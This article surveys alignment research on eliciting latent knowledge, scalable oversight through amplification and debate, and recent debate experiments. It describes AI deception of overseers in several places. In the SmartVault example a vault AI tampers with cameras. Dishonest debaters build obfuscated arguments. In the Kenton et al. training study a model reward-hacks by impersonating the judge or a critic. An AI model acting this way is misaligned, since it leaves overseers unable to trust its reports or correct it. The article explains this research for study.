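# How eliciting latent knowledge relates to interpretability, debate, amplification and weak-to-strong generalization

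## Getting a model to report what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained AI model to answer questions with what it knows, including questions whose answers people cannot check. It is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the problem its name and usual form. It was a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organization that works mainly on alignment theory. ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Other researchers had been raising closely related problems for about a decade before the report, and ELK remains unsolved. In 2026 Anthropic listed it among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, unlike failures such as deception, which public benchmarks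 can at least roughly score.

The problem starts with how developers train models. They supply labeled examples, and an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the model's outputs are from the labels. Because people write or check the labels, training rewards agreement with human judgment, which is usually close enough to the truth that people can ignore the difference.

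*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) illustrates the gap with an everyday example. Asked what happens if you break a mirror, a language model answers that you get seven years of bad luck, because text about broken mirrors often continues that way. Asked whether the bad luck is real, the same model answers that it is a superstition. (The second exchange is imagined, but anyone who used the models of that period will find it believable.) The model had the correct information but didn't use it in the first answer. ELK is about errors that, unlike this one, no reader can catch.

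Amplification, debate, weak-to-strong generalization and interpretability are research programs relevant to this problem. They apply at different steps, which are easiest to see in the example that Christiano and colleagues built.

### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond with too many sensors and actuators for a person to operate well, so an AI operates them. The AI's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. People rate predicted footage, another model learns to predict their ratings, and a search procedure looks for action sequences whose predicted footage would rate highly. Some of those sequences stop a thief. Others swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. A person cannot tell these outcomes apart, because the footage looks equally good and the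 actions are too complicated to follow. But to predict correctly what a hacked camera will show, the predictor must represent the hack somewhere in its computation.

Christiano and colleagues favor adding independent sensors, such as more cameras, but don't rely on them, because a sufficiently clever plan might defeat all of them at once, and because an owner who keeps adding sensors to guard the diamond against the vault's own AI is already in an unstable position. They would rather ask the AI, for each plan, whether the footage shows what is really in the room. If it answered truthfully, people could reject every plan that involves tampering without understanding how the tampering works.

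Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what it means for the predictor to "know" about the hack, but they offer informal signs. Some feature of the predictor's computation should reliably track the fact, and this tracking should account for part of the predictor's low loss. The researchers also restrict the questions to what they call the narrow case, plain questions about the world whose answers would be clear to anyone who had seen everything that happened. This includes whether a thief has carried the diamond out of the room, but not whether it is still the same diamond after someone has replaced its atoms one at a time over many years.

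The reporter is the component that answers the questions. It is a second output attached to the predictor, so it can use everything the predictor has computed about the situation, and it needs its own training.

### Two reporters with the same loss

The natural way to train a reporter is on questions that people can answer. At first, a weak AI runs the vault, and any tampering it attempts would be obvious on camera. People watch and say whether the diamond is still there, and the reporter learns from their answers. One then hopes that the reporter keeps answering correctly when a much stronger AI runs the vault and people can no longer follow what is happening.

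At least two different reporters would do perfectly on that training set. Christiano and colleagues describe them by supposing that both the predictor and the human reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The person's net has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". A direct translator maps what the predictor represents into human terms. It goes through the points, finds the diamond, and sets the person's variable to match. A human simulator uses only the predicted footage and the actions. It works out what a person would conclude from seeing them and gives that as its answer.

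People judged every training case correctly, so the two reporters give identical answers and have identical loss on those cases. They differ only when people can't see the tampering, where the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. This is underdetermined generalization, in which several rules fit the training data equally well but differ on new cases. If training happens to produce the human simulator, asking it questions doesn't help, because the search procedure will again favor plans that fool people.

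Any systematic error by the people labeling the data makes training favor the human simulator over the direct translator. If a labeler marks the diamond as safe in a clip where a thief has taken it, the human simulator reproduces the mistake, while the direct translator does not and gets a higher loss. Christiano and colleagues report that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the same failure earlier, put more weight on this issue than they do. They think that careful labeling, AI critics that point out possible mistakes, and the removal of suspicious examples could reduce errors enough. The error rate needed depends on how much data the reporter requires. A rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be enough for 10,000 examples, but a billion examples would require something like one in a billion, which they regard as hard but perhaps achievable. They set errors aside because perfect labels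 would still give both reporters the same loss.

Christiano considered how worrying a tie is in a separate post, *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, which calls the two reporters the "intended policy" and the "instrumental policy". According to the post, a large share of the optimists among machine learning researchers expect capable models to generalize in the intended way. A decent argument for this is that the predictor has already worked out where the diamond is, so looking up the answer ought to be simpler than simulating a person's whole train of thought. But a predictor that forecasts a world with people in it may already contain a good model of people. The reporter could easily reuse that model, whereas it would have to build the translation into human language from scratch. Both arguments are about which rule is easier to learn, and neither can be settled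 by looking at the loss.

### The standard a solution has to meet

ARC counts a training method as a failure if it could produce a human simulator. Under this worst-case standard, a method must work however the predictor thinks, so one plausible counterexample defeats it. ARC applies the standard through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a situation, including how the predictor works inside, where that training could yield a reporter that gives plainly wrong answers despite the predictor's knowledge. The builder must then propose another method, unless they can show that the breaker's story is incoherent or that training would find the good reporter after all.

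Christiano defends the approach in *My research methodology*, partly because thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice. There is also a concern that a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to replace it.

Nobody expects a real neural network to be a tidy Bayes net, but Christiano argues that powerful models will probably do some reasoning of this kind among much else, and says he has seen no alignment scheme that works *because* the model is messy. A method that fails on the simple case is therefore unlikely to work on the complicated one. This seems right, but ARC acknowledges that its worst-case standard may miss strategies that exploit structure in realistic models. A theoretical counterexample is thus weak evidence that a method will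 fail on the models people train next year, and a good experimental result on today's models does little to show that a method meets the worst-case standard. Much of the apparent disagreement between ELK and the more experimental programs comes from this difference in what they are trying to establish.

The other demand is competitiveness, meaning that a safe method should use little more computation than training the unsafe system would. Christiano and colleagues compare each proposal with an "unaligned benchmark", the model a developer would train without regard for honesty. The modified model must do the original task about as well and run about as fast, and its training must use a similar amount of computation. It must also answer questions, and never give an answer when it unambiguously "knows" a better one. ELK would be much easier without the competitiveness requirement, since a large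 enough team could study each plan for decades before approving it, but developers in a hurry would skip such a procedure and deploy the unsafe model. *My research methodology* argues that it matters a great deal whether the aligned version needs 1.01 times as much computation or 101 times as much.

### A worked example with two features

A model with two inputs is enough to show how training can resolve the tie for reasons unrelated to truth. One input, t, represents what is true, and the other, b, represents what a person believes. Each is either +1 (the diamond is there) or −1 (it is gone). In every training case the person is right, so t, b and the label are all equal.

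The model outputs pt + qb, where p and q are its weights. It fits the training data with zero loss whenever p + q = 1. The weights (1, 0) give the direct translator and (0, 1) give the human simulator, but other pairs, such as (½, ½) and (3, −2), fit equally well.

*Deep learning* (2021), a review of the statistical theory, gives the standard result for linear models with squared loss. If the weights start at zero, gradient descent arrives at the minimum-norm solution, the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. In this example, every training input is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and each training step moves the weights along the direction of a training input, so the two weights stay equal and stop at ½ each. When tampering succeeds, t = −1 and b = +1, so the output is −½ + ½ = 0 and the model gives no answer either way.

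Now suppose the model stores b at twice the scale, so the second input is 2b. A perfect fit now requires p + 2q = 1. The training inputs all lie along (1, 2), so q ends up twice p, and the solution is p = 1/5 and q = 2/5. In the tampering case the output is −1/5 + 2 × 2/5 = +0.6, so the model reports the belief. The labels are the same as before and contain no mistakes, and the loss is still zero.

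For a general scale s the output in the tampering case is (s² − 1)/(s² + 1):

| Scale of b (t has scale 1) | Weight on t | Weight on b | Output when t = −1 and b = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.6 (the truth) |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.6 (the belief) |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.8 (the belief) |

Scale here stands in for salience, meaning how readily training picks out a concept that a model already represents. As the top row shows, if the truth is the more salient of the two concepts, training on easy questions works and no special method is needed.

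The starting point also matters because, according to *Deep learning*, gradient descent from an arbitrary start goes to the solution nearest to that start. If the scales are equal again and the model starts at (0, 1), it already fits every label, so training never moves it, and it outputs +1 in the tampering case. A reporter that starts from a network already good at predicting what people say may be in roughly the same position.

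Real networks are not linear, so the arithmetic does not carry over unchanged. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) repeats the minimum-norm result for linear regression and then shows that it changes for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. The minimum-norm solution for such a network can depend on only a subset of the training examples, and the data determine which subset. The qualitative point has more support. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) varied separately how well a feature predicts the label and how "available" it is to the network. Deep nonlinear models sometimes relied on the more available feature even though the other was more predictive, which is a stronger effect than breaking a tie. But the features in that work had nothing to do with truth or belief, and it leaves open which of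 those would be more available inside a large predictor. In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Christiano wrote that researchers have "only very crude tools to control how models generalize".

### Three places to intervene

Another approach is to change the labels. If the two-feature example includes a single tampering case with the correct label, −1, the only perfect fit is p = 1 and q = 0, the direct translator. If that case has the label a deceived person would give, +1, the only perfect fit is the human simulator. This approach therefore requires someone to correctly label a case that an unaided person would get wrong. Amplification splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to AI assistants, and trains a model on the combined answer. The hope is that a person with this help can judge cases they would misjudge alone. Debate trains two AI systems to argue for opposite answers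 in front of a weaker judge. If each side exposes the flaws in the other's case, the verdict should be a better label than the judge's unaided opinion. Christiano and colleagues doubt that better labels are enough by themselves, because a reporter might simulate the better-informed person instead.

Designers can also keep the same labels and influence which of the rules that fit them training selects. A regularizer is a term added to the training objective that favors some rules over others that fit the data equally well. In the example with equal scales, penalizing squared weight on b four times as heavily as squared weight on t gives p = 4/5 and q = 1/5, so the reporter answers the tampering case correctly, with an output of −0.6. This was easy only because the example identifies which feature is which. For a real predictor, the designer has no such list and needs some property, such as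 simplicity or speed, that separates the two reporters. Research on weak-to-strong generalization studies the same choice experimentally. Researchers train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels and measure whether it outperforms that supervisor. When it does, training has produced something better than a faithful copy of the supervisor's judgments, and researchers can look for methods that make this happen more often.

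The remaining place to look is inside the model. Interpretability researchers examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, to work out what they represent and how the network uses them. In the SmartVault, they would find the predictor's representation of the diamond and read it directly, without a reporter trained on human answers. In the two-feature example, this means looking at t and ignoring the output. But a real predictor's variables have no labels, and researchers may find one that tracks whether the diamond is there and another that tracks whether a person would think so, with the two agreeing in every case the researchers can check.

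## How amplification and debate extend human judgment

Amplification and debate both try to improve the labels. They are forms of scalable oversight, which uses AI to improve human supervision. Both rely on the fact that people can often check a small piece of an argument when they can't check the whole.

Suppose someone wants to know whether the diamond will still be in the SmartVault after a long, complicated plan is carried out. They can't tell from reading the plan, but they could if they had reliable answers to three narrower questions: does any step move the diamond, does any step interfere with the cameras, and does any step let a stranger into the room? Any question that is still too hard can be split into three more. If every question is split for four rounds, the result is a tree of questions with 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 leaves, each about something as small as whether one motor turns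 at one moment. Assume that a person can answer any single leaf unaided.

Working through this tree by hand is tedious but possible. A person would answer the 81 leaves, then build another 40 answers (27 + 9 + 3 + 1) from the ones below them. Ten more rounds of splitting would give about 4.8 million leaves. Amplification avoids this work by training a model to stand in for the tree, and debate avoids it by examining only one branch.

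### Amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a cycle for training a model, which they call X:

1. A person takes a question and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. The person reads the answer and writes another subquestion, up to a fixed number.
3. The person combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
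4. X trains on the original question paired with the person's final answer, so that it learns to give that answer directly.

The cycle then repeats with the improved X as the assistant. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this imitative amplification, because the model learns to imitate a person who has access to the model. Other versions would use the assisted person's judgment as a reward.

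At the start X answers at random, so its help is worthless and the person can answer only the leaves. X learns to copy those answers. The person can then answer questions one level up, because the assistants now give usable answers to the parts, and X learns to copy those answers too. In the vault example, X learns one more level on each pass and reaches the top question on the fifth, though in practice the passes overlap. Nobody reads all 81 answers, since whoever handles the top question reads only three. If all goes well, the final model's answers approximate those that an enormous team of copies of the person would have given.

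To save human time, Christiano and his co-authors also trained a second model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and this model then generated most of the training data. They tested the scheme on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points. The first model, X, learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. Amplification needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas the model trained on true answers needed tens of millions of labeled examples.

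A hand-written program stood in for the person in all five problems, so the experiments show that training can stay stable while its target keeps moving and nobody supplies the right answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show that people can split interesting real questions into parts. Training compares only the model's final answers, so the model may reach them by a shortcut that looks nothing like the person's decomposition. That freedom helps with competitiveness, because splitting a problem into independent pieces is often a slow way to solve it.

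### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification better (*AI safety via debate*, 2018). Two AI debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both debaters, usually two copies of one model, to win this zero-sum game. After training, they can use the opening answer without running the rest of the debate.

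In the vault example, one debater claims that the diamond is safe and gives three supporting answers: nothing moves it, nothing interferes with the cameras, and nobody gets in. The opponent disputes the answer about the cameras. The first debater supports that answer with three narrower ones, and the opponent again picks one to dispute. After four picks, they reach one of the 81 leaves, and the judge checks only that leaf.

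Checking one leaf can settle the question because the opponent chooses the path to it. If the top answer is false, at least one of its three supporting answers must be false, and so on down the tree, so an opponent who always picks a false answer will end at a false leaf. If the top answer is true, the first debater can support it with true answers all the way down, and every path ends at a true leaf. The method assumes, as Irving and colleagues put it, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They treat whether this holds in a particular setting as an empirical question.

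Some of the rules would look odd in a human debate. A debater can win by exposing one false statement, even if the opponent has made several good points. A debater who abandons one line of argument for another loses. Neither debater has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. The judge should also reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify the admission, since otherwise debaters would still give confident answers to questions that are too hard.

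Debate differs from amplification mainly in who looks for the weak point in an answer. In basic amplification, a person has to think of the useful subquestions, while in debate the opponent does. This gives debate an advantage when finding the right subquestion is beyond human ability. But amplification gives feedback on each step, whereas debate gives one reward for the whole exchange.

### What the theory assumes

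Irving and colleagues studied the theoretical limits of debate by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If this judge answers questions directly, it can solve the problems in the class P. If a model proposes an answer and the judge only checks it, the class grows to NP. Each further round of argument potentially enlarges the class. With a polynomial number of rounds, optimal play can resolve every problem in PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can work out with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In theory, amplification can also solve every problem in PSPACE if it recurses to polynomial depth.

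Counting primes shows how debate can let a judge check a claim without redoing all the work behind it. Suppose a debater claims to know how many primes there are below 2²⁰, about a million, and splits the total into a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too. The opponent picks a half whose count is wrong, and the debater splits that count in the same way. After 20 halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. For numbers below 2²⁰⁰ the judge would need only 200 rounds, although no computer could check that many numbers one by one.

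The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the judge applies a fixed rule without error. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. They worried more about the human judge, who might believe whatever they wanted to hear or lose track of a long argument. The assumption of unlimited computing power also turned out to be a serious problem.

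### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates in which people played both the debaters and the judge. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to block most of them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. The researchers blocked this by letting the opponent question a saved copy of that debater who did not know what had been said since. They found no fix for obfuscated arguments, which are long, false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find with reasonable effort.

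Suppose a dishonest debater defends the claim that the diamond is safe with an argument of 1,000 steps. Every step is necessary and exactly one is false. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is false. The honest debater can do no better than choose a step at random, which finds the flaw one time in 1,000. If the judge is willing to check ten steps, the chance of finding it rises to 1%, and a 50% chance requires 500 checks.

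A judge who refused to trust arguments like this would also reject correct arguments that need 1,000 steps. A dishonest opponent can object to a correct argument by claiming that it must contain a flaw somewhere. Ten random checks will find no flaw in the correct argument and, 99% of the time, none in the false one either, so the judge learns almost nothing from them.

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for building such arguments. The debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right and would have about a 50% chance of being true if their answer were wrong. They argue that the subclaim supports the answer, then repeat the process to support the subclaim. They don't need to know which subclaims are false. After enough repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer has many false claims to build on, all of which sound like things an honest debater might say.

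The simplest illustration is a debate over whether a large number is prime. A fast test can show that the number is not prime without finding any of its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that it is prime because it has no factors below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but finding out which would help to factor the number, and there is no known efficient way to do that. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular case would fool a real judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. They found no comparable warning sign in the physics questions they studied.

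The PSPACE result doesn't rule the problem out because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who would find the flaw. For debaters restricted to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano conclude that the judge can trust only answers in a much smaller class called MA, roughly those with a proof short enough for an efficient checker to read in full. They expect the problem to limit amplification too.

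Barnes and Christiano had a goal close to that of ELK, a mechanism that could learn anything a model knows. They distinguish knowledge gained through step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by generalizing over many examples. An expert may be right to be 90% confident in a diagnosis without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check. A predictor that has learned what a looped camera feed looks like could be in the same position. Debate helps most when the model's reasons can be broken into steps, and Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough to verify this way.

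Random checks are more effective when an argument's conclusion can survive some false steps. If the conclusion could be false only when at least 300 of the 1,000 steps were false, checking ten steps at random would expose a false conclusion about 97% of the time.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win with limited computation, but the debaters must write out the complete argument that a human could check. This gives up the main attraction of debate, which was examining one path through the tree of arguments and leaving the rest unwritten.

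*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single path but gives the debaters different jobs. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims. The estimator only assigns probabilities to the subclaims and doesn't have to find a flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability looks wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim. If the prover named the right direction, it gains in proportion to the estimator's error. Otherwise it loses.

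The same false 1,000-step argument can be collapsed into one round. The estimator knows that one step is false but not which, so it gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true and the conclusion almost none. These estimates are consistent because they describe an argument with exactly one false step in an unknown place. The prover now has to show that one of the estimates is wrong. If it bets that a randomly chosen step is more than 99.9% likely to be true, it gains 0.001 in the 999 cases where the step is true and loses 0.999 in the one case where it is false, so on average it gains nothing. The dishonest side therefore can't profit from ignorance of the flaw's location, as it could in ordinary debate.

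A real version would use several rounds with only a few subclaims in each, because the bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

The guarantee has two parts. First, an honest prover that can answer every subquestion and has a stable way of splitting the problem can secure a positive expected payoff against any estimator. Second, for every prover, including dishonest ones, some estimator using not much more computation than the prover can hold the prover's average payoff to roughly what its share of correct answers warrants. At the resulting equilibrium, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly.

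A split into subclaims is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of differing from the truth, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. This must hold for every ε and however the errors coincide. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. The claim that most studies support the drug has ρ = 4, so modest doubts about individual studies don't overturn it. An argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps has ρ = 1,000, because a 0.1% chance of error in each step can add up to certain failure.

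The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds. If every answer in the vault tree depends on all three of its subanswers, then ρ = 3, and four rounds require about 3⁴ = 81 debates, which is no better than checking every leaf. If any two of the three subanswers would be enough and all three are true, then ρ = 1.5 and four rounds require about 5 debates. The protocol therefore suits conclusions that rest on several overlapping pieces of evidence. It will reject some correct arguments, including long proofs in which every step matters, but it protects against dishonest provers even without stability. For mathematical subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that software can check.

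An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, since corrected, caused by how it defined stability. The proof shows that a good estimator of modest size exists, but a larger limitation remains, which is that the proof needs the true answers to construct one. In practice, training would have to find such an estimator without them.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made the first attempt to train the whole protocol. Their prover and estimator both started from a one-billion-parameter language model and debated questions about long passages, with larger models checking the final claims. During training, the players exploited each other's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou argue that size alone doesn't explain this failure, because gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the equilibrium the theory describes. That may be right, but results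 from models this small are weak evidence for it. Even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to output a valid probability.

### Judges who lack information

When Irving and colleagues proposed debate, no language model could argue better than a person. They suggested giving the debaters information that the judge lacked, so that a gap in knowledge would stand in for a gap in reasoning ability. In their experiment, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they chose to reveal. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of digits correctly. When an honest player and a liar chose the six pixels in a debate, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, and without that rule the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4%.

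Later researchers used written stories. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a design in which the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't, and can show the judge verified quotations. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Early experiments with short debates found no benefit, but Khan and colleagues reported clear gains in 2024 using language models as debaters. In the same year, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* showed for the first time that training models to debate could make the judge more accurate.

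A judge in these experiments may only need someone to find the right quotation. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the story too, which suggests that some of the gain came from retrieving evidence. In another 2024 study, Zachary Kenton and others gave judges the same information as the debaters and found smaller and less consistent benefits. That arrangement is closer to ELK, where the vault's owner has the predicted footage and the full list of actions but can't work out what they mean.

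### Judges who lack ability

Elasky and colleagues tested judges that could see everything, using 976 programming problems and 120 abstract visual puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution, and another copy of that model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The researchers scored judges on how well they identified both correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approved everything would score poorly.

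| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in judge's score with debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
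| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In those pairings, the judge also checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judges tended to summarize its opinion without testing it. For gpt-oss, the share of correct verdicts that involved some independent checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. The judge's ability to solve the problems didn't predict where debate would help, since Gemini 3 Flash could solve only about one puzzle in eight. A later write-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added a mathematics setting and described the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

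Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the pairings where debate helped, further rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. This is a little awkward for the theory that debate gets its power from following an argument through many rounds. The experiment supports getting a second opinion from a capable critic, but offers little evidence for or against debates with many rounds.

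Some judges may do better with a less adversarial format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with the collaborative procedure, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

The largest of these recent studies with human judges is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 507 judgments on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. When the researchers combined several judges' votes and weighted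 them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Although the debaters had no secret documents, many of the judges probably lacked facts more than reasoning ability. Most of them could have looked up the answers to questions such as whether a commercial market for supersonic aircraft ever existed. This makes the result less relevant to ELK than a test of judges who lacked ability would be.

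Weaker AI models gained less from the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not statistically significant), and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger of these models already knew most of the answers, which left debate little room to help. Still, the results from Carro and colleagues give developers reason to be cautious about replacing human judges with cheap models.

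### Training against a weaker judge

All of these recent experiments used debaters that had not been trained to win. Training is a harder test, because the debaters can learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge saw the whole problem and solution, so its disadvantage was in ability, not information. In the baseline, the model earned reward when the judge accepted its solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned reward when the judge rejected the solution.

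The baseline model soon began reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task. It inserted text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of solutions. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline, and stayed near its peak. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that model. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but the stability probably matters more, because developers couldn't tell when to stop training if a task had no known answers.

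Debate needed extra rules to achieve this. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training. Limits of up to 150 words prevented it but made subtle errors harder to explain. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic started inventing quotations. Letting the solver reply kept the judge more accurate, so extra rounds may matter more during training than Elasky and colleagues found when they only collected verdicts.

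Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic separately, using the true answers. It learned to classify solutions accurately as correct or incorrect, but it improved only slowly when trained to convince the weaker judge of the correct verdict.

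## Why better human judgment does not settle which reporter is learned

Christiano and colleagues conclude that training could produce a human simulator even if amplification and debate work, so that the assistants are honest, obfuscated arguments are manageable, and people correctly label many cases that would once have fooled them. Christiano had looked for obstacles to debate and amplification, and he thought the most severe ones would arise even if both methods worked as intended.

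The argument goes through three ways of getting better labels. Each rules out some bad reporter, but another bad reporter still fits the new labels.

### Letting the operator write the labels

A person who labels footage has to work out what happened from what they can see. A trusted person could instead operate the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then write the labels from their knowledge of what they did.

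Suppose the camera has 100 software vulnerabilities that a person could think of, and the operator builds a plan around one of them. A watcher thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has touched the camera. A watcher who checked three vulnerabilities at random would catch this trick 3% of the time. A reporter that simulates the watcher would therefore get most of these cases wrong, while a direct translator would get them right whenever the predictor had noticed the trick.

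But the operator has no concepts that the watcher lacks, and the watcher would have understood the plan if the operator had explained it. A reporter could therefore simulate an unusually thorough watcher who checks for all 100 vulnerabilities. The simulated watcher can't be perfectly thorough, because some inferences, such as recovering an encrypted message, are infeasible for any computer, but it only has to do the best it can with the predicted footage. It would then overlook a trick only when the predictor had overlooked it too. The direct translator would also be wrong in those cases, so the two reporters would again perform equally well.

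The two reporters give different answers once the vault's AI uses something no person knows. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that human physicists don't know. The thorough watcher doesn't know to check for this and says the diamond is safe. The operator's labels don't help, because a human operator could have found this attack only by luck and would have been as surprised by it as the watcher.

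### Teaching people more

If the problem is that people don't know enough, AI assistants could teach them, for example through amplification or debate. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" loosely to mean everything people do to improve their understanding of the world, from reading books to running experiments. They suppose that assistants speed this up enormously and report the results honestly. A person with this help could operate the vault using physics that no unaided person understands, and then label what happened.

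Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans for the vault. In 800, a thief visibly takes the diamond, and in 100 the diamond stays safe. People can judge all 900 unaided. In another 80, tampering hides the theft from an unaided person but not from a person with assistants. In the last 20, the tampering depends on something that even the assisted person doesn't understand. That person would see spotless footage and say the diamond was safe, so nobody can label these 20 correctly.

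| Reporter | Errors on the 980 labeled plans | Errors on the other 20 | Plans it approves | Share of approved plans that lose the diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates an unaided person | 80 | 20 | 200 | 50% |
| Simulates an assisted person | 0 | 20 | 120 | 17% |
| Direct translator | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |

The extra labels rule out the reporter that simulates an unaided person. They also reduce the chance of losing the diamond from one in two to one in six if the search procedure picks an approved plan at random. A search that favors the best-looking footage could lose the diamond more often than that, because faking a perfect picture may be easier than protecting a diamond. But the direct translator and the simulator of an assisted person fit all 980 labels equally well.

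The earlier two-feature example gives the same result when we add a third input, a, for what an assisted person believes, alongside t for the truth and b for what an unaided person believes. The three weights must add up to 1 to fit the 900 easy plans, and the weight on b must be zero to fit the 80 harder ones as well. The weights on t and a must then add up to 1, which is the original equation with the assisted person in place of the unaided one. If t and a have equal scales, training splits the weight evenly between them, and the reporter gives no answer on the last 20 plans.

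The scales might not be equal, though. A predictor trained on ordinary data has presumably learned a lot about what ordinary people believe, and much less about what someone with many scientific assistants would conclude. If a is less salient than b was, training moves toward the truth, and the extra labels help with more than the 80 plans they cover. This is a reason for some optimism about better labels in practice, but it doesn't meet ARC's worst-case standard because it depends on how a particular predictor represents people.

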